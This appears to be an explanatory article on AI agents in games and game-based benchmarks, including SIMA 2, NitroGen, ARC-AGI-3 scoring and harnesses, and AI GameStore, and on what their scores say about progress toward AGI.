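A suitable system appeared less than two and a half years after the date Legg predicted, which is a small error for a forecast made in 2011. One reader defended the date by arguing that researchers could have built such a system in 2019 if they had really tried. That may be true, but Legg predicted that he would see one, so the date was still wrong.

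### SIMA 2 in games it had not played

DeepMind's later agents play modern three-dimensional games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced the first version of SIMA, which followed short instructions such as "go to the campfire". The agent showed early signs of transfer, as it could use some basic skills in environments outside its training. Its successor, described in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), appeared in November 2025. The team, which includes Legg, built the new agent on Gemini, Google's family of models for text, images, audio and video. Like a human player, SIMA 2 works from the image on the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse.

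DeepMind trained SIMA 2 in ten environments, seven of them commercial games, and held out several others. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, and in a set of Minecraft tasks, SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by over 10%. It completed tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft categories, while the first SIMA did so in only two. SIMA 2 also got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game, while a person gave it instructions. It could navigate photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, another DeepMind model.

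These results show success on new games, but they don't measure how much the earlier games contributed. Comparing SIMA 2 with the first SIMA doesn't isolate that contribution, because the underlying model changed as well as the training. Gemini was also trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft, so "held out" means only that the agent had not played it during training. The team tested two versions of Gemini without game training, and they succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks, but those tests were in the ten training environments. The same test in ASKA would help show whether SIMA 2's success there came from playing other games or from Gemini's general knowledge.

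An experiment in the Genie worlds comes closer to measuring transfer. SIMA 2 practised in generated city scenes, where one Gemini model set the tasks and another scored the attempts. The team then compared the agent's performance before and after this practice in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The agent did better on most tasks after the practice. The tasks mostly involved finding and walking to an object, so the experiment covers a narrow range of skills.

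The team also tested people who had played video games, but not these. On their first attempts at a sample of tasks, they succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The team counted only first attempts because people learned the mechanics within two or three tasks and were no longer beginners. It concludes that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of a first-time player, but warns against relying too heavily on the comparison, because people more often ran out of time and the agent more often explored badly. Comparing the next ten attempts would better measure learning.

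SIMA 2 can also improve through practice. It first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA and eventually passed the success threshold on all of them, according to the Gemini model that scored its attempts.

Game training made SIMA 2 worse at mathematics and science, which does not usually happen to people when they learn a new game. It scored 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test and about 20% lower on a science test.

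SIMA 2 arguably matches Legg's proto-AGI better than Gato does, because its underlying model can process sound. But it arrived almost six years after his deadline, and the team's tests used pictures and text.

### Game-TARS and NitroGen

ByteDance's agent, Game-TARS, also uses the keyboard and mouse. According to *Game-TARS* (2025), it trained on more than 20,000 hours of recorded play, along with other computer tasks. In held-out tests, it played three-dimensional browser games nearly as well as people new to them and beat general models such as GPT-5 at shooting games. Like most of the SIMA 2 results, these comparisons show success on unfamiliar games. The score difference between Game-TARS and GPT-5 does not measure transfer, because GPT-5 is not an untrained copy of Game-TARS.

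Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) made the direct comparison in *NitroGen*. They collected internet videos in which players show a picture of their controller on screen, and trained a program to read the button presses from it. This gave them 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. NitroGen learned to imitate the players by predicting their next 16 actions from one image.

To measure transfer, the researchers left one game out of the training data and then fine-tuned NitroGen on a limited amount of play from it. They gave an identical network with no earlier training the same data and the same amount of computing. They did this for two games:

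- In a dungeon game that the player sees from above at an angle, earlier training raised the rate of completed tasks by an average of 10%.
- In a three-dimensional action role-playing game, it raised the rate by an average of 25%. Games of this type were more common in the training data.

These are relative gains. If the untrained network completed 40% of tasks, a 25% gain would bring the rate to 50%.

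Magne and colleagues also compared types of task within the role-playing game. When the networks had only 30 hours of play to learn from, earlier training improved combat by 52% and navigation by 25%, but improved tasks that depended on the game's own mechanics by only 5%. NitroGen had learned skills that are useful in many action games, such as dodging and attacking, but these helped little where the game worked differently from others. The agent reacts to what is on the screen and cannot plan far ahead, so it has no obvious way to work out an unfamiliar mechanic. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3, which give players no instructions, focus on the ability to do this.

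## Games with unknown rules, scored by number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 is the third in a series of tests that grew out of a definition by the AI researcher François Chollet. In 2019 he defined general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently and solve new problems that nobody designed or trained the system for (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). An intelligent system, by this definition, becomes good at unfamiliar tasks after little experience. Skill at a particular task is only weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or hand-written rules.

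Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure also favours quick learners, since slow ones collect less reward. But an agent could score well on it because of years of training before the test. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count earlier training in its score either, but its games are meant to be too unusual for that training to have covered them.

The first two tests in the series use static puzzles. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule is different in every puzzle. The test dates from 2019. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Chollet then announced that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, had scored 75.7% (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take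 a person about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, suspects that some of this progress came from practice on similar puzzles. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Those are the colours ARC puzzles use, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of this kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. Keeping the test puzzles secret does not help much if the practice puzzles are nearly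 the same.

### The games

The Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test has 135 games in three sets:

- The 25 public games demonstrate the format. They are deliberately easier, and the Foundation does not accept scores on them as evidence of progress.
- The 55 semi-private games are for testing commercial models. The models run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk of a leak.
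- The 55 fully private games are for the Foundation's prize competition.

The private games use many mechanics that do not appear in the public ones, which makes practising on the public set less useful.

On each turn the player receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, or a sequence of grids that shows an animation. The player responds with one of up to seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

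Players are not told the rules or the goal. A language model is told in its prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. In the public game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol, has to change it until it matches a target, and must reach the goal before running out of energy, which each refuelling station restores only once. The player has to discover all of this by trying things and watching the grid.

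The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", which limits how much a player's cultural knowledge can help. They do assume that players expect objects to persist and collide, understand simple geometry and physics, and can recognise when something on the screen is pursuing a goal.

The designers also checked whether the games were different enough from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also checked that levels were hard to win by luck. A player acting at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though the designers accept some lucky wins on the first level, which serves as a tutorial. Random play wins LS20's first level once in 355 attempts.

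ARC-AGI-3 tests the discovery of rules more than raw perception. A language model receives each grid as text that gives the exact colour of every cell. It still has to group the cells into objects, but this is much easier than interpreting a camera image or even an Atari screen. The test therefore only partly meets Legg's condition about perceptual streams.

### Tests with people

The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants attended 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had about 20 minutes for each game, and the typical attempt lasted just over seven minutes.

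Ten people tried each game the Foundation considered for the final sets. A game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it, and many of the games were each finished by six or more people. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

### Relative human action efficiency

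The score compares the number of actions a player needed with the number that people needed. For level $l$ of a game, the current version of the paper, dated 20 April 2026, gives

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

- $a_l$ is the number of actions the agent took on the level. Reasoning between moves does not count.
- $h_l$ is the human baseline. The testers rank the people who finished the level by how few actions they used and take the one in the middle. With an even number of finishers, they take the slower of the middle two.
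- 1.15 is a cap, which stops an agent from gaining a huge score by finding a shortcut on one level.

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that uses 20 gets (10/20)² = 25%, and one that uses 100 gets (10/100)² = 1%. On the official leaderboard, however, the second agent would get nothing, because the Foundation saves money by stopping an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A stopped agent also can't reach later levels.

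The score for a whole game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. If the agent finishes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, its score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \cdots + k}{1 + 2 + \cdots + n},\ \frac{1 \cdot S_1 + 2 \cdot S_2 + \cdots + n \cdot S_n}{1 + 2 + \cdots + n}\right)$$

Unfinished levels count as zero. The final result, which the Foundation calls relative human action efficiency (RHAE), is the average of $E$ over all games.

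The paper's own examples use five levels. Suppose an agent finishes four of the five levels in such a game:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Ratio | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 1.20, capped at 1.15 | 132% | 2.65 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | – | 0% | 0.00 |

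The last column adds up to 6.57, and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 43.8%. The first term in the formula limits an agent with four finished levels to 10/15, or 66.7%. The limit doesn't affect this agent's score, but without it, an agent that finished the same four levels at the capped efficiency would get 88%.

The paper is unclear about the highest possible level score. Its text gives 115%, but its formula squares the cap, which allows 132%. With a maximum of 115%, the example would come to 41.5%.

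Early reports describe stricter rules. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, published at the launch in March, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, and a level score could not exceed 100%. By 20 April the Foundation had moved the baseline to the middle finisher and raised the cap to 115%. The best launch score rose from 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, up from 0.25%), but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. More lenient rules should not lower a score, so the Foundation may also have run some models again. Under both sets of rules, the models of March 2026 could barely play these games.

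### From below 1% to 62.7%

Scores on the semi-private games rose quickly over the next six months. The table uses the official harness, the software that connects a model to the game, which gives every model the same minimal interface:

| Model | Developer | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
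| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had just reached 7.8%, the newsletter writer Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the chart's line would put saturation at the end of the year. The next two entries were in line with that projection. In a separate result, GPT-6 Astra already scored 99.9% in September, on a harness with better memory.

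It is less clear how much of the rise reflects a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games without seeing the private ones. ARC Prize credits the improvement to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since practice on puzzle games could improve a model's reasoning about such games in particular.

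On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it roughly tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, but the results can't establish what Anthropic did. This independent evidence is a reason to treat the jump to 30.2% as an upper estimate of the general improvement.

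### What a model keeps between moves

OpenAI argued in July 2026 that its low scores came largely from the harness. The official one worked roughly like this:

1. It sent the model the current grid, along with a record of earlier grids, moves and replies.
2. The model reasoned privately and then wrote a reply that ended with an action.
3. The harness carried out the action and added the reply to the record.
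4. It discarded the private reasoning.
5. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages.

After each move, the model could therefore see the move but not the reasoning behind it, apart from any notes in its reply. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most about 42 grids. Some levels take people several hundred actions.

OpenAI changed the last two steps in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It kept the private reasoning, and instead of dropping old messages it used compaction, which summarises the model's history when it grows too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. In one game where no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, it finished all six levels. OpenAI uses both settings in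 its own products and did not invent them for this test.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. These scores aren't comparable because OpenAI used the easier public games, while Opus 5 was scored on the semi-private ones. The increase from 13.3% to 38.3% is a valid comparison, since the model and the games stayed the same.

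ARC Prize wanted a shared, minimal harness to make models from different companies easier to compare and to keep human ingenuity out of the score. A developer who knows the games can use a harness to give a model advice that the people in San Francisco did not receive. With enough of this advice, the result mostly reflects the developer's intelligence.

The Foundation supports the second reason with an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run code to search its own history. Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 rose from 0% to 97.1% with this harness, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it. The Decoder describes this as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one.

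The result is weaker than it sounds. TR87 is not one of the three games that *ARC-AGI-3* lists as the researchers' targets. If the researchers had not seen it, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. BP35 also seems to be unusually difficult. In later experiments by Sergey Rodionov, eight attempts on it with GPT-5.4 all scored below 25%, though some of the same agents got full marks on other games. The Duke test does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and control the game well enough to reach 97.1% on TR87.

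Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he objects to harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has since used two harnesses. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

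ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both, at each level of reasoning effort that OpenAI offers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (thousands) | Provider Adapter cost (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26 | $17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37 | $18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41 | $19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48 | $19 |
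| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38 | $21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50 | $23 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored almost the same at every level of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, its score depended heavily on effort, presumably because the model had to work out the game again at each move. That would also explain why the Standard runs cost more. Oddly, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

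The Standard harness is better for ranking models, because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because the human players remembered what they had just been thinking. ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions too. A person might struggle under those conditions, with only written notes to connect one move to the next, but nobody seems to have tested people that way.

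### Agents that write a model of the game

Other researchers have given models more help than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness that has the model write down its theory of the game as a program. The agent works in a loop:

1. It writes a program that predicts the next grid from the current one and an action.
2. The harness replays all the recorded moves through the program and reports every wrong prediction.
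3. The agent searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that should reach a goal or test an uncertain rule. This uses no actions in the real game.
4. It plays the sequence, and the harness interrupts as soon as a prediction fails.

With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games and finished every game in fewer actions than the human baseline. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary tool for programmers, which also lets it keep notes and run code.

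Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of the harness and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions. With the full harness, it scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with a description in words reduced the score to 58.8%, and removing the interruption after a failed prediction reduced it to 52.4%. In one LS20 run without that interruption, the agent assumed it could reuse the refuelling stations. It continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, went back to a spent station and ran out of energy.

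Rodionov (2026) found in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that the advantage of writing programs suggested by these results depends on the model. He compared an agent that only had to describe the game in words with others that also had to maintain a program, simplify it regularly, or check it against recorded moves. All the agents were allowed to run code. With GPT-5.5, having to maintain a program lowered the score. The version with all three requirements always scored highest, though sometimes by less than a point, and it used about two to three times as many resources as the agent that only had to describe the game.

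The choice of model usually mattered more. The four agents' average score rose from 34% with GPT-5.4 to 73% with GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning effort. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent that worked in words finished all 183 public levels in 10,111 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. It scored 96%, and the agent with all three requirements scored 99%. A strong enough model apparently needs little of the structure that helped weaker ones.

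Small changes to an agent can still raise its score, even when they add no information about the games. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), Rodionov used the same agent for three unrelated kinds of task and changed one instruction to encourage it to stop and report when it had difficulty. A simple script then told it to continue. This raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points. Moving the decision to restart a failed level from the model to a script closed roughly 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to an agent built for ARC-AGI-3. The model already had the convention for restarting but did not always follow it well. Extra computation may explain part of both improvements, because the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the changes themselves.

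All of these agents played the public games. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name from his agents, but GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games and could have been trained on them. The studies are therefore better evidence about which harness features help than about how well the agents would do on unfamiliar games. They also show that a score is hard to interpret without knowing the harness, since GPT-5.6 Sol has scored anywhere from 13% to 99% on the same 25 games.

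### Objections to the baseline and the squared penalty

Scores such as "humans 100%, AI 7.8%" depend on the number of actions taken, so they don't mean that people complete every game or that the AI completes one in 13. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Alberto writes that people reliably score above 90%, but gives no measurements for this in his discussion of the result. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, though its estimate is plausible given how the Foundation sets the baseline. On this estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% was about four-fifths of the average tester's score.

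The baseline also excludes anyone who gave up. If four of the ten players finish a difficult level, the Foundation uses the third-fastest of those four, who is third among all ten. If only two finish, it uses the second. The "median" person is therefore closer to average on easy levels than on hard ones, which have the greatest weight. *ARC-AGI-3* defends the baseline as strong but representative performance. That is a reasonable standard for a test, but it makes "human-level" mean the level of a fairly successful player.

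Squaring the ratio makes the scores harder to interpret. A player who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would also score 48%, although most people would say this player had mastered the games. The Foundation squares the ratio because an agent could otherwise earn half the marks with twice the baseline number of actions, which would blur the difference between efficient play and extensive trial and error. The Foundation could also have shown that difference by separately reporting the share of levels finished and the average number of actions on them.

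The penalty mattered less than the ARC Prize Foundation had expected. Before the launch, it thought AI systems might solve games but need far more exploration than people. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game usually finishes it about as efficiently as a person. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Recent models' low scores probably come mostly from unfinished levels, which would count as zero under any formula.

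Another problem is that counting only actions favors models, which can reason at length before every move without losing points. People were paid to finish games and had a time limit, so they had little reason to think for ten minutes to save one click. The Foundation chose to count actions because they measure how much experience of the game a player needed, which is the quantity in Chollet's definition. It reports computing costs separately, and people remain much more efficient by that measure. Astra's 99.9% score cost about $340 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

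### Whether saturation amounts to AGI

Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (28 October 2026) gives the same two scores and notes that they don't settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. OpenAI had not published a result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks.

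ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games follow fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The games all share one small format, and each has a definite end. Real problems are often open-ended and may have no solution. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and efficient learning in 55 puzzle games covers a small part of that.

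ARC Prize says that it ruled out saturation as proof of AGI when it launched the benchmark. Launch is the right time to do so, because a later objection could look like another case of critics rejecting a test once a machine has passed it. But the Foundation also wrote that its official leaderboard was meant to give the public a sense of how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence. If so, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% under the same minimal interface should change people's estimates, even if no score would be proof.

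How much it should change them depends on the chance that a system could do this well while human-level AI was still far off. The Foundation had published three preview games in July 2025, more than a year before Astra's results, so developers had time to train for the format. The Witness scores also suggest that practice on similar games may have helped at least one earlier model. On the other hand, the private games differ from the public ones, and the Foundation had expected AI to take longer to reach this level of action efficiency. Astra also learned each game while playing it, whereas DQN and Agent57 needed a separate training run for each game. A set of games in a format new to both people and models would help show how much of this ability is general.

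## Vision-language models on ordinary video games

In ARC-AGI-3, a model receives an exact grid as text, and nothing changes until it moves. An ordinary video game shows moving images and keeps running while the player thinks. Since 2024, researchers have tested general AI models on such games. Many of these models are vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce only text. Their developers did not build them mainly to play games, and they need a harness to play.

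Ying and colleagues built such a harness for AI GameStore, their test using remakes of popular phone and computer games. It repeats four steps:

1. The harness pauses the game and sends the model recent screenshots, its recent actions, a description of the game, the available keys and the model's own notes.
2. The model writes out some brief reasoning and five sets of key presses, each covering 0.2 seconds of play.
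3. It also updates its notes, which it will receive again in the next round.
4. The harness runs the game for one second with those key presses.

After 120 rounds, the model has played for two minutes. Its weights don't change during play, so it can build on a discovery only if it has written the discovery down or can still find it in the recent screenshots and actions.

This setup meets Legg's condition about perceptual streams better than a text grid does, because the model itself has to find the objects in the picture. But the model receives only still images and has to choose a full second of key presses before it can check the result, whereas a person watches continuously and can correct a jump in mid-air.

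The setup also relaxes the condition that the machine should learn the games. The model gets a description of roughly what to do and has two minutes to work out the rest. It probably transfers a good deal from its training, which must have included plenty of text about games. The test can't measure that transfer because it has no untrained copy of the model for comparison.

### Sampling from the games people make

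Ying and colleagues want to test machines on the "Multiverse of Human Games", which is every game that people have designed or could design for one another, weighted by how likely people are to create it and pass it on. They argue that people make games as small versions of real activities, such as planning a campaign, judging what a rival will do or navigating unfamiliar terrain. A machine that could learn any of these games as well as a typical person would therefore have most of the skills that human life requires. People also keep inventing games, so the supply of new tests would not run out.

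The argument is a better case for testing models on a wide range of games than for claiming that games cover nearly everything. People keep the games they enjoy, but much human work is tedious or takes months, so few popular games resemble tasks like checking a long contract for errors. Sales charts are also skewed towards games that suit phones and short attention spans.

To choose the first 100 games, Ying and colleagues took the top 100 in each of five categories in 15 countries from Apple's App Store, 7,500 entries in all, and added 500 independent games from the computer game shop Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether each game could be played in a few minutes, could run in a web browser, had a measurable result and required little specialised knowledge. The last condition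 excluded games like poker.

The researchers could not use the original games because of copyright, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each one from a description. Automatic tests checked for bugs, and then one of the researchers played the game and told the model what to fix. This took about five rounds and half an hour per game. Every remake has keyboard controls, several levels and a score that rises as the player makes progress. The researchers published ten and kept 90 private.

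They also checked whether the remakes resembled the originals. After playing a remake, 25 people watched a clip of the original and a clip of some other game, and rated each clip's similarity to the remake from 0 to 100. For similarity of mechanics, the originals averaged 86 and the other games averaged 17. This is good evidence that the remakes of the ten public games resemble the originals, but the check covered only those ten.

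### Two minutes of play

Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people online. Each person played ten randomly assigned games once, for 120 seconds per game, so about ten or eleven people played each game. Seven models from 2025 played every game three times: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL.

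The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged about 8.5% of the human median, and the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. On 30% to 40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median. On most of the others they typically scored 10% to 30%, and on a few easy games they beat the human median.

Some of GPT-5.2's failures were basic. In a puzzle that involves sorting coloured water into tubes, it kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the game does not allow. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped. In a game modelled on *Angry Birds*, it often fired horizontally, ignoring gravity, or fired away from the targets.

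Three raters had scored each game from 0 to 5 on how much it demanded of seven abilities. The researchers could therefore compare the models' results on games with different main demands. Their breakdown covers 98 games:

| Main demand of the game | Games | Models' score (human median = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Timing and coordination | 38 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
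| Several abilities equally | 29 | 4.7 |
| Learning how the game works | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that the models were weakest in memory, planning and learning how a game works. They base this on a broader comparison, which counts every game that makes a given demand. Their conclusion fits the water puzzle, but the evidence for memory is weak. No game has memory as its main demand, and the average memory rating is only 0.2 out of 5. The games that need memory also tend to need other abilities, so a model could fail one of them for a different reason.

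### What the geometric mean does

For each game $g$, Ying and colleagues calculate

$$s_g = \text{clip}\left(100 \times \frac{\text{model's score}}{\text{human median score}},\ 1,\ 10{,}000\right)$$

The clip function raises any result below 1 to 1 and lowers any result above 10,000 to 10,000. The overall score is the geometric mean of the 100 results, which means multiplying them together and taking the hundredth root:

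$$G = \left(s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_{100}\right)^{1/100}$$

A geometric mean gives much more weight to failures than an ordinary average does. Suppose a model scores 100, 20 and 1 on three games. The arithmetic mean is about 40, but the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the scores' product, is about 13. Doubling the lowest score from 1 to 2 raises the geometric mean by 26%, the same as doubling the highest from 100 to 200.

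The geometric mean avoids the problem that Breakout caused for DQN's mean, where one very high score inflated the average. A model that scored 10,000 on one game and 1 on the other 99 would have an arithmetic mean of about 101, slightly above the human median, but a geometric mean of 1.1.

The drawback is that the overall score depends on the minimum score, which the researchers had to choose. Suppose a model gets the minimum on 35 games and an overall score of 8.3. Its geometric mean on the other 65 games is then about 26. If it earned no points on those 35 games, lowering the minimum from 1 to 0.1 would cut its overall score to 3.7, even though it had played the same way. The overall score therefore mixes moderate results on most games with near-total failure on the rest, and the share of games in each group is more informative.

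An individual person would probably also score below 100 on this scale. Someone who matched the median on 90 games and earned nothing on ten would get 63. The fair comparison for a model is a typical person's geometric mean, which is probably far above 8.5.

This formula also favours the models because, unlike the human-normalised score for Atari, it doesn't subtract what random play would earn. In a game that gives points for almost anything, a model could reach 10% of the human median without understanding much.

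### The limits of the result

Two minutes is enough to show how quickly a player grasps a simple game, and giving people and models the same game time avoids the problem that the Atari agents had far more practice than people. But the test can't show who would be better after an hour. It also leaves out anything that takes long to develop, such as managing an economy or following a story. Narrative games, simulations and real-time strategy games are underrepresented among the 100 games.

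A bigger reason for caution is that nobody seems to have published AI GameStore scores for the models of mid-2026. The closest result is a small check by Ying and colleagues, who gave the ten public games to Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. It scored 12.5, compared with 5.9 for Opus 4.5 in the standard harness, and used about 60% more text per game. The model and the harness both changed, so it's unclear which mattered more.

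Opus 4.6 had scored only 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Scores on AI GameStore may not have risen as much, because it also requires reading pictures and timing key presses. Still, a score from late 2025 is poor evidence of what the best models can do a year later.

### Real time and paused play

Many of the models took at least 20 minutes to play two minutes of AI GameStore, or about ten seconds per round. In a game that runs at 60 frames a second, 600 frames would pass while such a model chose its next keys, and its character would usually die before the model acted.

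*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten popular games from the 1990s, both in real time and in a "Lite" version where the game waits for each action. It asked the models to finish the games and gave them only the picture and a general description of the goals and controls. The best result was 0.48% of the benchmark in real time and 1.6% in the Lite version. Slow thinking was a serious handicap, but the models remained near the start of the games even when it was removed.

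The AI GameStore results also suggest that slow reactions are not the main problem. On games that demand little timing, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy, the top models did about as well as on the whole set. They should have done much better on those games if reaction speed were the main obstacle.

Whether pausing is fair depends on what the test is for. It makes sense in a test of whether a model understands a game, because faster chips could shorten the delay without improving the understanding. But it also gives the model an advantage over human players, who don't get ten seconds to consider each second of play. Legg's milestone does not mention speed, but a system that can't respond in real time could not drive a car or look after a child.

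### Text in place of pictures

Other tests remove the problem of perception by describing the game in words. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) combines six games that range from following simple instructions on a grid to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. Most of the games generate a new world for each attempt, so a model can't succeed by memorising a solution. A typical observation is "a wall 5 steps ahead", and the model replies with an action in words. Each model gets between five and 25 attempts at every task, according to the *BALROG* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

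Paglieri and colleagues then added a picture of the current screen to the same text. This should do no harm to a player who can ignore it, but some of the models of 2024 got worse:

| Model | Text only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0% | 25.8% |

Gemini's improvement with pictures is probably an artefact of how the scores were averaged. One of the six games, TextWorld, has no pictures, so the second column presumably averages only the other five. Gemini scored zero on TextWorld because Google's safety filter blocked the prompts. Without that zero, its text-only average would be 25.2%, almost the same as its average with pictures.

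The models also failed to apply information they could state correctly. When the researchers asked about NetHack in a separate conversation, the models correctly answered that rotten food can kill the player, but during the game they ate it and died. In any test that asks a model questions about a task, a good answer does not guarantee that the model will act on it.

*GVGAI-LLM* (2025) also replaces pictures with text, showing each scene as a grid of characters. It draws on the simple arcade-style games of the General Video Game AI competition. Researchers can quickly write new games for it in a special game description language, which makes it harder for AI developers to train models for the test.

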